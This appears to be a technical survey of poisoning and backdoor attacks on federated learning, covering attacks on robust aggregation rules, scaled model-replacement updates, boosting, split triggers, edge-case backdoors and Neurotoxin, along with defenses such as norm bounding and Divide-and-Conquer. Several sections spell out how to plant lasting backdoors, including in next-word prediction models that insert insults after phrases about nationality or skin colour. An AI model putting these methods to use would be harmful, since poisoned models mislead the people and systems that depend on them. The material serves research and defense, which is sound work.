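*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) shows that if $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious and send $-\epsilon$ times the honest mean, plain averaging produces the honest mean multiplied by $(n - f - f\epsilon)/n$. The aggregate changes sign once $\epsilon$ exceeds $(n-f)/f$, which is 4 if a fifth of the clients are malicious.

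Against the median, a large $\epsilon$ works best. In a small example from *Fall of Empires*, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. Any two malicious values below all the honest ones would give the same median. When the attackers are one short of a majority, the median is the lowest honest value, and Xie and colleagues prove that it has the wrong sign on average if the true value is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$. With 12 of 25 clients malicious, that threshold is about $0.29\sigma$.

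Krum rejects distant updates, so an attacker facing it picks a small $\epsilon$. In one example, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, while three malicious clients send −0.1. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbors, and it selects the update with the lowest score. Each malicious update has the other two malicious updates at distance zero and the honest updates 0 and 0.02 as its next neighbors, for a score of 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1.

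Xie and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, letting the model train for a while before the attack began. With 12 malicious clients (48%), the median failed for every positive $\epsilon$ they tried. Training made no progress even at $\epsilon = 0$, when the malicious clients sent only zeros. With 11 malicious clients (44%), Krum failed for small $\epsilon$ and at $\epsilon = 1$, but withstood $\epsilon = 10$. Both shares are close to the most that the rules are meant to tolerate.

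The result also explains why the rules had passed their inventors' tests. Yin and colleagues tested with flipped labels, which probably scatter malicious values on both sides of the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues reversed the gradient but also made it very large, and Krum handles that version well.

### Searching for the worst update a rule accepts

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can run it on a trial update and see whether the update gets through. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned this into an optimization problem that the attacker solves afresh in every round. Let $s_j$ be 1 if parameter $j$ would rise without the attack and −1 if it would fall. The attacker chooses the malicious updates $\Delta'_1, \dots, \Delta'_f$ to maximize

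$$s^\top\left[F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n) - F(\Delta'_1,\dots,\Delta'_f,\Delta_{f+1},\dots,\Delta_n)\right]$$

The attack's deviation is the total distance it pushes the parameters against the direction they would have moved without it. Small deviations add up over many rounds.

For Krum, the problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Fang and colleagues restrict the malicious update to the form $-\lambda s$, which moves every parameter by the same amount $\lambda$ in the wrong direction. The other malicious clients send nearly the same update to support it. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, each Krum score covers an update's 78 nearest neighbors. For the malicious update, 19 of these come from the other malicious clients and are almost no distance away, so only the distances to 59 honest updates add much to its score. The attacker computes an upper bound on $\lambda$ from the distances between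 honest updates, then starts there and halves $\lambda$ until Krum picks the malicious update.

For the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues proved which attack is best. All malicious clients send values below the lowest honest one if the parameter would otherwise rise, and above the highest if it would otherwise fall. The server trims all of these values, but it also trims the same number of honest values from the opposite end. If 20 of 100 clients are attackers and they send low values, the server averages the lowest 60 of the 80 honest values. When honest values are normally distributed, that average is about $0.42\sigma$ below the honest mean. The same attack moves the median by about $0.3\sigma$. The formula from *A Little Is Enough* gives $0.29\sigma$ for these numbers, so that attack moves the median almost as far without sending any outlying value.

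An attacker who cannot see the honest updates estimates $s$, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from its own clients. It then attacks the trimmed mean and the median by sending values three to four estimated standard deviations from the mean, which very probably lie beyond every honest value.

Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 20 of 100 clients malicious, moderately different data across clients, and a server that knew the number of attackers. For a neural network trained on MNIST, the error rates were:

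| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Attacker sees only its own clients | Attacker sees all updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Knowing the other clients' updates helped attackers only a little against Krum but more against the trimmed mean. The attacks are consistent with the error bounds that Yin and colleagues proved for the median and trimmed mean. Those bounds describe how the error changes with the number of clients and examples, but only up to an unspecified constant, which can be large enough that a model within the bound is still useless.

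### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), improved on this search and also showed how to attack a server whose rule is unknown. Every malicious client sends

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \bar{\Delta} + \gamma p$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average of the honest updates that the attacker knows or can compute, $p$ is a fixed harmful direction, and $\gamma$ is the distance to go in that direction. If the attacker knows the rule, it looks for the $\gamma$ that moves the aggregate farthest from $\bar{\Delta}$. For Krum, this means the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still picks the malicious update. For Multi-Krum, all the malicious updates must be among those selected.

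Fang and colleagues stop halving as soon as the rule accepts an update, so the value they use may be little more than half of the largest acceptable one. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr keep adjusting $\gamma$, raising it after a success and lowering it after a failure, and halve the step each time until the changes become negligible.

An attacker who does not know the rule needs a substitute for the test. Nearly all robust rules penalize updates that lie far from the others, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr require the malicious update to lie no farther out than honest updates do. They propose two versions of this constraint, with $i$ and $j$ ranging over the honest updates that the attacker knows. Min-Max limits the largest distance to any honest update:

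$$\max_i \|\Delta_{\text{mal}} - \Delta_i\| \le \max_{i,j} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of the squared distances:

$$\sum_i \|\Delta_{\text{mal}} - \Delta_i\|^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

In the earlier example of five honest clients that send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the largest distance between any two values is 0.3, so the attacker can send a value as low as 0.9 under Min-Max. Under Min-Sum, the attacker can send 0.88. The two limits hardly differ with so few values, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr expect Min-Sum to be stricter in practice and to keep the malicious update closer to the honest average.

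Both constraints usually allow a much larger shift than *A Little Is Enough* does. When a model has many parameters and the honest updates all scatter by about the same amount, they allow a shift of roughly one standard deviation per parameter. With ten attackers among 50 clients, the formula for $z$ in *A Little Is Enough* allows a quarter of that.

The direction $p$ also matters. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried the reversed honest average, the reversed signs of that average, and the negative standard deviations of the parameters. Against Krum on MNIST, the reversed average made the model 4.7 points more accurate, while the reversed signs lowered its accuracy by 24.1 points. An attacker with 20 clients can choose a direction in advance by simulating a small federation with 20 honest and four malicious members and seeing which direction does the most harm. The most harmful direction in the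 simulation was also the most harmful in the real training run.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy are lost on CIFAR-10 when 10 of 50 clients are malicious. The attacker sees only its own clients' data. The attacks in the Fang and "tailored" columns use knowledge of the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang | Tailored | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
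|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 19.8 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 11.2 | 35.3 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 11.8 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 12.9 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.6 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

The tailored attack needed only 5% of the clients to reduce accuracy under Krum to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. For the other rules, the best attack designed without knowing the rule did about as much damage as the tailored one, so keeping the rule secret is a weak defense.

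Choosing clients at random for each round helps more. When the server used only ten of the 50 clients per round, the loss under the trimmed mean fell from 45.8 to 14.0 points, even against an attacker who knew the rule and all the honest updates. In many rounds, the server picked few or no malicious clients.

### Divide-and-Conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed a defense, Divide-and-Conquer, around the one thing that their attacks have in common. Each malicious update may look ordinary by its distance, but together they form a group that lies off to one side of the honest updates. The server can look for the direction in which the updates differ most and check who lies far out along it:

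1. It picks a random subset of the parameters, 10,000 in the experiments, because the computation is too expensive for the full model.
2. It subtracts the mean of all updates and finds the direction of greatest variance, the top singular vector $v$.
3. It gives each client a score, the squared length of its centered update along $v$.
4. It removes the clients with the highest scores. Their number is a chosen multiple of $f$, so the operator has to estimate how many clients are malicious.
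5. It may repeat this with other random subsets. It then averages the full updates of the clients that survived every time.

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the clients is malicious, and the honest and malicious updates each have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Scores of this kind separate the two groups, up to a small fraction of errors, if the squared distance between their means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, this corresponds to a distance of about $5.5\sigma$. A shift of only $0.25\sigma$ in each of 10,000 parameters puts the means $25\sigma$ apart. An attack that is too small to see in any single parameter is therefore easy to detect from all the parameters together, provided that honest errors in different parameters are uncorrelated.

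When 20% of clients were malicious and the attacker knew all the honest updates, the most damaging attack on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 6.1 points under Divide-and-Conquer, compared with 36.8 points under the best of the older rules. The 6.1-point loss came from an adaptive attack. The attacker knew the algorithm and adjusted $\gamma$ to get as many malicious updates as possible past it, but could not know which parameters the server would sample.

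These results hold for clients with similar data. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing, honest updates point in many directions, and the direction of greatest variance no longer identifies the attackers. An attacker who knew all the honest updates reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3% with Min-Sum. An attacker who saw only its own clients' data reduced it by at most 12.7 percentage points.

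In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) look for other signs of manipulation. The server applies lossy compression to each update and measures the resulting changes, such as those in its direction and its share of near-zero values. It then takes a weighted median, giving less weight to clients whose results differ from the majority's. Shome and Eiers tested the method against six attacks on three datasets, with nine of 25 clients malicious. It had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations and came within 1.7 points of the best defense in the rest. Like the main tests of Divide-and-Conquer, these tests used clients with similar data.

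Yue and colleagues let the server choose among several defenses during training, reasoning that each one can be defeated by some attack. They then devised Trapsetter, an attack on this combination. It steers the global model toward a nearby set of parameters that performs badly, so the model never has to move far from where it would otherwise have gone. Trapsetter did 5 to 15% more damage than earlier attacks, but they assume the attacker has access to every client's data, which federated learning is designed to prevent.

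### Attacks that need less knowledge

Most of these attacks become weaker when the attacker has to guess what honest clients send. Another cause of weakness, according to Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) in *PoisonedFL*, is that earlier attacks coordinate the malicious clients within a round but not across rounds, so their effects partly cancel out. If an attack moves the model by the same small distance in each of 1,000 rounds, the model ends up only about 32 steps away (the square root of 1,000) when the directions are unrelated, but 1,000 steps away when the direction never changes. PoisonedFL therefore keeps the malicious updates consistent across rounds, and it needs neither the updates nor the data of genuine clients.

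The explanation fits attacks that reverse the current honest update, which changes from round to round. It fits *A Little Is Enough* less well, because the original version of the attack raises every parameter in every round.

PoisonedFL relies on fake clients, which an attacker can run on emulators instead of breaking into real phones. According to *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), an attacker can use them to control the roughly 20% of clients that earlier attacks typically require, but a server that verifies its clients may detect the fakes. Compromising real devices is harder, because 20% of a million participants is 200,000 phones, and most attacks also need those phones to exchange data and agree on an update in every round. That traffic can reveal the compromised phones, and the command server that coordinates them is a single point of failure.

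In XFED, the malicious clients do not communicate with each other. Mouri and colleagues imagine malware that infects phones, waits until a phone takes part in training, and then alters its update. Each infected client computes its own honest update and adds a harmful direction to it, much as in Min-Max. It cannot measure how widely the honest updates vary, so it uses the sequence of global models the server has sent it to estimate how large the harmful addition should be. It also does not know the aggregation rule.

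The attackers are not fully independent. An attack without collusion is defined as one in which attackers share no new information during training, but the malware can carry common instructions from the start, and all infected clients in the same rounds receive the same global models. XFED also does not reduce the number of devices an attacker must infect. Mouri and colleagues only expect that an attacker could control a large share of clients more easily with malware than with fake clients.

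In tests on six datasets, XFED got past eight defenses, five of them robust aggregation rules, and did more damage than six earlier attacks. Mouri and colleagues found that a server can limit the damage if it holds a small trusted dataset to compare updates with, but they object that this breaks a basic principle of federated learning, that the server stores no client data.

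## Replacing the global model with one scaled-up update

An attacker whose updates must look like honest ones needs many clients and many rounds. Against plain averaging, one client can plant a backdoor in a single round by sending a very large update instead. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit et al., 2018) calls this attack model replacement. The attacker trains its own model, $X$, which does the ordinary task about as well as the global model but also contains the backdoor. It then chooses its update so that the server's average equals $X$.

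### The scaling factor

A single client can set a plain average to any value it chooses, as Blanchard and colleagues proved. In model replacement, the average multiplied by the server learning rate $\eta_s$ has to equal $X - w_t$, the difference between the attacker's model and the global one. With $n$ equally weighted clients in the round, malicious client $n$ therefore has to send

$$\Delta_n = \frac{n}{\eta_s}(X - w_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\Delta_i \approx \frac{n}{\eta_s}(X - w_t)$$

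The approximation leaves out the honest updates, which the attacker cannot see. Near convergence, the omission causes little error. The model has already learned what the clients' data have in common, so the remaining honest updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data and nearly cancel when added up.

Suppose 100 clients take part in a round and $\eta_s = 1$, so the factor is 100. One parameter is 0.50 in the global model and 0.53 in the attacker's model, so the attacker sends 100 × 0.03 = 3. If the 99 honest values scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, their sum is typically about 0.2. This shifts the average by 0.002, so the parameter lands within a few thousandths of 0.53. Early in training, the honest clients might all send about 0.02 instead. Their sum is then about 1.98, and the parameter overshoots to about 0.55.

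An attacker who knows neither $n$ nor $\eta_s$ can raise the scaling factor from round to round and check whether the backdoor appears in the global model. The exact value matters little. In a test where full replacement required a factor of 100, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that smaller factors also gave high attack success rates and larger ones did not ruin the model.

### Pictures and next words

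Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried the attack on two tasks. For CIFAR-10, they divided the images unevenly among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. For next-word prediction, they treated 83,293 Reddit users as clients, with 100 training in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a sentence such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a chosen word. The scaling factor was 100 in both tasks.

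One attacker raised the attack success rate to almost 100% in one round, without affecting ordinary accuracy. Poisoned data without scaling failed to plant the backdoor in one round. After the scaled attack, the success rate declined gradually over the next 95 rounds, at a speed that depended on the backdoor. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, probably because green cars look more like the honest clients' pictures. A common phrase with a rare ending, "like driving Jeep", faded faster than most of the other sentence backdoors but still worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted in the first rounds of training, when honest updates are large and point the same way, soon disappeared, while those planted near convergence tended to last.

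The image results come from a narrow test. The researchers held back three pictures per backdoor and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. They also gave the attacker all the pictures with the chosen feature. If honest clients have similar pictures with correct labels, the attack still works, but the backdoor fades sooner.

An attacker with several clients can renew the backdoor whenever the server selects one of them. On the Reddit task, eight malicious users out of about 80,000 achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. The server would select one of the eight only about once in that time, so most of this success came from a single update. An attacker who only poisoned data needed 400 users according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of all users (about 2,000) according to its results section.

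### Constrain-and-scale

An update 100 times its natural length is easy to spot if the server can see individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore let the attacker train against the server's detector. The attacker's model minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on a mixture of clean and backdoored examples, so minimizing it improves accuracy on both. The second measures how abnormal the model would look to the detector, for instance by its distance or angle from the global model. With $\alpha = 1$ the attacker ignores detection, while lowering $\alpha$ makes the model look more normal but weakens the backdoor somewhat. After training, the attacker scales the model's difference from the global model as before.

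If the detector checks only length, a simpler method works better. The attacker trains without the second term and then scales the update to exactly the longest that the server accepts, $S$:

$$\gamma = \frac{S}{\|X - w_t\|}$$

Several malicious clients can each send an update of length $S$ in the same direction. When five of the 100 clients in a round were malicious, their updates looked normal and still achieved a 50% success rate on the Reddit task. If the server keeps $S$ secret, the attacker can estimate it by training a few models honestly and measuring the lengths of their updates.

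Testing each client's model for accuracy doesn't help much when data differ between clients. In 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 without an attack, 28 of the 100 honest clients submitted at least one model that did no better than guessing.

Robust aggregation rules gave mixed protection. Under Krum, the attacker does not need to scale an update, because the server applies a single client's update unchanged. Malicious clients can all submit a backdoored model close to the global model, where Krum is most likely to choose it. Median aggregation resists replacement, but it lowered next-word accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, reports that robust rules generally handle scaled updates better than subtle ones. Krum was the exception because the scaled updates resembled one another, an explanation that requires at least two attackers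 in the round.

### Boosting only the malicious part

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) describes a related attack for a client that takes part from the beginning. In the main experiment, one of ten clients was malicious and all ten trained in every round. They trained the model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and the attacker wanted it to label one particular sandal as a sneaker.

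In the basic version, the attacker trains on that one picture with the wrong label and multiplies the resulting update by ten. Bhagoji and colleagues call this explicit boosting. After three rounds the global model was highly confident in the wrong label and still learned to classify the other pictures. But a server could catch the attack by adding each update to the global model separately and testing the result, because the attacker's update alone produced a much less accurate model.

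To pass such a test, the attacker adds two goals: low loss on its own honest data, and a short distance to the honest clients' average update from the previous round. It can calculate that average from the change in the global model. Minimizing everything together kept the malicious model within ten percentage points of the required accuracy in 10 of 15 rounds. Alternating minimization, which separates the goals, did better. In each pass over the data, the attacker

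1. trains toward the wrong label,
2. multiplies only that change by the boosting factor, and
3. takes ten training steps on the honest data and the distance goal, starting from the result.

The malicious model's accuracy was then close to the global model's, and the range of its update's distances to honest updates overlapped with the range of distances among honest updates. The disguise slowed the attack slightly. By the fourth round, the global model gave the wrong label with a confidence of 0.88, compared with 0.99 for plain boosting. If the attacker also assumed that the other clients would repeat their last combined update, and started training from the resulting model, the confidence rose to 1.0.

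The method also worked against robust aggregation rules. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds with a boosting factor of only 2. With median aggregation, the attacker reached a confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds without boosting.

The two groups criticized each other's attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues objected that model replacement fails before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that boosting makes the network forget the attack quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. These objections apply to different attackers. A hacked phone that the server selects only once would need to use model replacement late in training, while a malicious organization in a group of ten takes part in every round anyway.

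Both attacks need careful tuning, which showed in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates averaged over plain averaging and 17 defenses, with clients that all take part in every round:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures with a trigger, no scaling | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Model replacement | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Distributed backdoor | 39.6% | 63.3% |
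| Alternating minimization | 43.0% | 5.1% |

Plain data poisoning performed best, although it had failed in the earlier single-round tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity, since it has few settings to adapt to each dataset. Constant participation probably also helped, because an attacker who contributes in every round has less need to scale up its updates.

### Splitting the trigger among clients

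A distributed backdoor divides the trigger among several malicious clients. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used a trigger of four short bars in the corner of a picture. Each of four clients trained on pictures with one of the bars and the attacker's label, and the attacker later used all four bars together. On MNIST, the distributed attack still succeeded 89% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for a single attacker who trained on the full trigger.

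The comparison matched the number of altered pixels but not the number of attackers. Four clients sent scaled updates in four different rounds, while the single attacker sent one. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed nineteen studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared split and full triggers used by the same attackers. They then ran that comparison on CIFAR-10. After 100 rounds without further attacks, the success rate for four clients with split triggers was 8.5 points higher than for one client that had attacked once, which agrees with the original finding. But the rate for four clients with the full trigger was 22.8 points higher than for that single attack, and one client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the four clients with the full trigger. Most of the advantage therefore came from sending more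 malicious updates.

Splitting can still help when the pieces are far apart. With one bar in each corner of the picture and no scaling, the split trigger beat the full one by 16.6 points after 100 honest rounds. Xie, Huang and colleagues had found the corner layout ineffective, but they tested it with scaled updates. Lian and colleagues also found that a model trained on separate pieces often responds to one piece alone. The best single piece typically succeeded 86% as often as the full trigger, compared with 19% in a model trained on the full trigger. A defense that removes the full trigger could therefore leave a working piece behind, although this did not happen in their tests.

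### Limiting the length of updates

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, answered model replacement with norm bounding. With a maximum length of $M$, the server replaces each update by

$$\frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_i\|/M)}$$

If the server scales down any update longer than $M$ to length $M$, one client can move the global model by at most $\eta_s M/n$ in a round, and $f$ colluding clients by at most $f\eta_s M/n$. The server has to measure each update's length to do this, so it needs extra cryptography if the updates are hidden from it.

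In the experiments, 30 clients trained in each round with $\eta_s = 1$, and for most of training 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. If a backdoored model lies at a distance of 2 from the global model, an attacker with no limit on update length can replace the global model in one round by sending an update of length 60. With updates limited to length $M = 3$, the attacker can move the model by only 3/30 = 0.1 per round, so it would have to attack in 20 successive rounds while honest clients pull the model back. With 100 clients per round, the same limit allows 0.03 per round, which would take 67 rounds, and with 6,500 phones it allows less than 0.0005.

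An attacker can stay within the limit by finding a backdoored model close to the global one. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) does this with backdoors that target rare inputs. Sun and colleagues tested an attacker that knew the limit, $M$. During training, it repeatedly pulled its model back to within $M/30$ of the global model, so that the update's length was at most $M$ after scaling.

They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, and the attacker wanted the model to read the sevens of 30 particular writers as ones. One attacker took part in every round. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the attack alone, but adding a little random noise to every parameter reduced the attack's success further. Even without a defense, the attack weakened when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues,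 they allowed honest clients to hold correctly labeled examples of the attacker's chosen inputs, which helps training undo the backdoor.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeats the experiment. The attack succeeded about 88% of the time without a defense and 16% with a limit of 5 plus noise. The defense worked less well on text. With a limit of 10, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still succeeded 60 to 70% of the time. In a model that classified the sentiment of tweets, the attack succeeded 43% of the time with a limit of 15 and 35% with the same limit plus noise.

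Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested clipping with noise on next-word prediction, with 1,000 clients in a round and each update's length limited to 15. The backdoor remained effective if 50 clients were malicious. Together, 50 clients can move the average by up to 50 × 15/1,000 = 0.75, which may be enough to plant a backdoor. In another of their tests, an update that planted one of these backdoors had a length of 53.3 after scaling by 80, so the backdoored model was only about 0.67 from the global one. Limits tight enough and noise strong enough to stop the attack also made the model much worse at its ordinary task.

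Norm bounding is weakest against attackers who participate often and don't scale their updates. Lian and colleagues gave an attacker four of 100 clients and trained for 200 rounds with ten clients per round, so the attacker sent about 80 unscaled malicious updates. Clipping with noise reduced the attack's success rate to 0.4% on MNIST but left it at 66% on Fashion-MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, clipping alone hardly changed the average success rate of seven data-poisoning and backdoor attacks on MNIST, which was 75.6% with clipping and 76.7% with plain averaging.

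## Backdoors that affect only rare inputs

Honest clients can undo a backdoor if they hold correctly labeled examples of the attacker's chosen inputs, as they did in Sun and colleagues' tests. An attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs that almost no honest client has. In *Attack of the Tails*, Hongyi Wang and colleagues call this an edge-case backdoor. It targets natural inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely appear in the training or test data, so the error is seldom corrected by honest training or revealed by an accuracy test.

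### Gathering rare inputs

Formally, an input is an edge case if its probability under the data distribution is at most some small $p$. Wang and colleagues exclude inputs with a probability of zero, which are easier to detect. They prepared attacks on five tasks:

| Task | Clients | Rare inputs | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
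| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 3,383 | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word |

Such examples are easy to collect. For the first task, Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photos from Google Images, set 49 aside for testing and rotated the rest to get 784 training examples. An attacker can check that its candidates are rare by running ordinary examples through a trained model, recording the outputs of the next-to-last layer, and fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to them, one per class. Candidates with a low density under this mixture are unusual. The Swedish sevens had far lower densities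 than ordinary digits.

The attacker then trains on a mixture of rare and ordinary examples. On CIFAR-10, the attack was weak when the mixture contained too few planes or only planes.

### Staying within a norm limit

An attacker who can only poison data trains normally on this mixture. One who controls the client's software can use projected gradient descent, as Sun and colleagues' attacker did. Whenever the attacker's model $w'$ is farther than a distance $r$ from the global model $w_t$, the attacker pulls it back:

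$$w' \leftarrow w_t + r\,\frac{w' - w_t}{\|w' - w_t\|}$$

After each projection, training continues from the new point. Shortening the update only at the end would remove part of the backdoor. With repeated projection, the attacker can use the later steps to search for a better backdoored model within the limit. Projecting once every ten steps worked better than projecting after every step.

If the server uses norm bounding, the attacker sets $r$ to the server's limit, which was 2 on CIFAR-10. To pass Krum, Multi-Krum or the geometric median, Wang and colleagues had to choose a smaller $r$ and shrink it further during training. An attacker who also uses model replacement needs a much smaller $r$, 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

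### Success against defenses

In the main tests, one attacker took part in every tenth round. On CIFAR-10, where each round had ten clients, one update in a hundred was malicious. Training started from models that already worked fairly well.

| Defense | Poisoned data only | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Geometric median (RFA) | Succeeds | Succeeds |
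| Multi-Krum | Fails on photographs, succeeds on tweets | Succeeds |
| Krum | Fails | Succeeds |

Krum even strengthened the second attack, since it sometimes applied the malicious update alone.

On the same digit data, Sun and colleagues had used a norm limit of 3 to stop an attacker who took part in every round. Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded under a stricter limit of 2, with an attacker in only every tenth round. An important difference is that no honest client in the later attack held any Swedish sevens. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the rare inputs with correct labels, the attack weakened on all five tasks, though it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of those inputs.

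They conclude that an attacker needs 0.5 to 1% of the clients, which on CIFAR-10 means one or two out of 200. The backdoor took longer to appear with fewer attacks. It was easier to plant in larger networks, but smaller ones did worse at their ordinary task.

### What the theory shows about prevention and detection

Wang and colleagues also argue that backdoors are hard to rule out in principle. Their first result starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a finished model err. Suppose that altering each of $K$ rare inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ would produce the attacker's answer. The attacker can get the same answer on the unaltered inputs by changing the weights $W_l$ of a single layer. The new weights $W_l'$ must leave the layer's output unchanged for ordinary inputs, and for each rare input must give the output that the altered version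 would have produced. The later layers then do the rest. Such weights exist, with

$$\|W_l' - W_l\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{K}}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's inputs, and it is small when some of those inputs are nearly identical. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $K = 100$ and $\rho = 0.5$, a change of size 2 is enough. A defense that ruled out every such change would therefore have to eliminate adversarial examples too. A matching lower bound shows that this construction needs a large change if a rare input closely resembles an ordinary one, so an attacker has reason to pick unusual inputs.

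The theorem assumes a fully connected network in which the layer's inputs are linearly independent across all the examples. That is impossible if there are more examples than the layer has inputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs could cover at most 4,096 examples, less than a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. The theorem also shows only that the harmful weights exist, not that a malicious client can move the average of many updates to them.

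The second result concerns detection by a defender who has both the trained network and a function that gives the correct answer for every input. Deciding whether the two differ anywhere is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs something other than zero for some input if and only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Comparing this network with one that always outputs zero then shows whether the formula can be satisfied. This is a worst-case result about specially built networks, and a real backdoored model may be much easier to recognize. The problem also differs from the one a defender faces, because no defender has a perfect answer function and every ordinary mistake would count as a difference.

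Wang and colleagues add that a gradient-based search will almost certainly miss a backdoor in an extremely small region of the input space. Their printed proof mistakenly uses the region where the average of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1 is at least ½, which is half of the space. Raising the threshold to ¾ repairs the proof, because the region's probability is then at most $e^{-n/8}$. But the argument relies on networks that output exactly zero outside the region, leaving no gradient to follow, and trained classifiers are rarely that flat.

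### Honest clients with unusual data

Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the attacker who only poisoned photographs by rejecting unfamiliar updates, including those from honest clients. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients some of the Southwest planes with correct labels. Krum never selected any of these clients, and Multi-Krum selected them occasionally, only when several were in the same round and their updates were similar to one another.

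In another test, 90 clients held similar shares of CIFAR-10, and one honest client also had 588 correctly labeled pictures of planes from WOW, another airline. Krum excluded both the attacker and this client, and the global model then classified WOW planes poorly. Without a defense, the model learned to recognize them but also learned the backdoor. The researchers measured fairness as the lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by the highest, and this ratio was lower with Krum.

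The test was extreme because more than half of the honest client's data showed planes from a single airline (an equal share of CIFAR-10 is about 556 pictures). Noise had a similar but less selective effect. Enough noise stopped the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy on correctly labeled Southwest planes more than on ordinary pictures. Even an operator who accepts these drawbacks gets little protection from Krum against an attacker who uses projected gradient descent.

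### Making a backdoor last

A backdoor can fade after the attacker stops taking part, and choosing rare inputs is one way to slow this. Another is to plant the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change, as *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) does. The method relies on the observation that a small fraction of the parameters accounts for most of the length of the honest clients' combined gradient.

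The attacker works out the last combined update from the change in the global model and marks the $k$ percent of parameters that changed most. It then trains on its poisoned data but sets the gradient to zero for the marked parameters at every step. This adds one line of code to an existing attack.

The researchers measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack until its success rate falls below 50%. The server used norm bounding throughout, with the tightest limit that did not harm training. One malicious client took part in each round of the attack, and except in the fourth row ten clients trained per round:

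| Backdoor | Rounds of attack | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult after a phrase about a nationality | 40 | 11 | 67 |
| Insult after a phrase about skin color | 80 | 78 | 123 |
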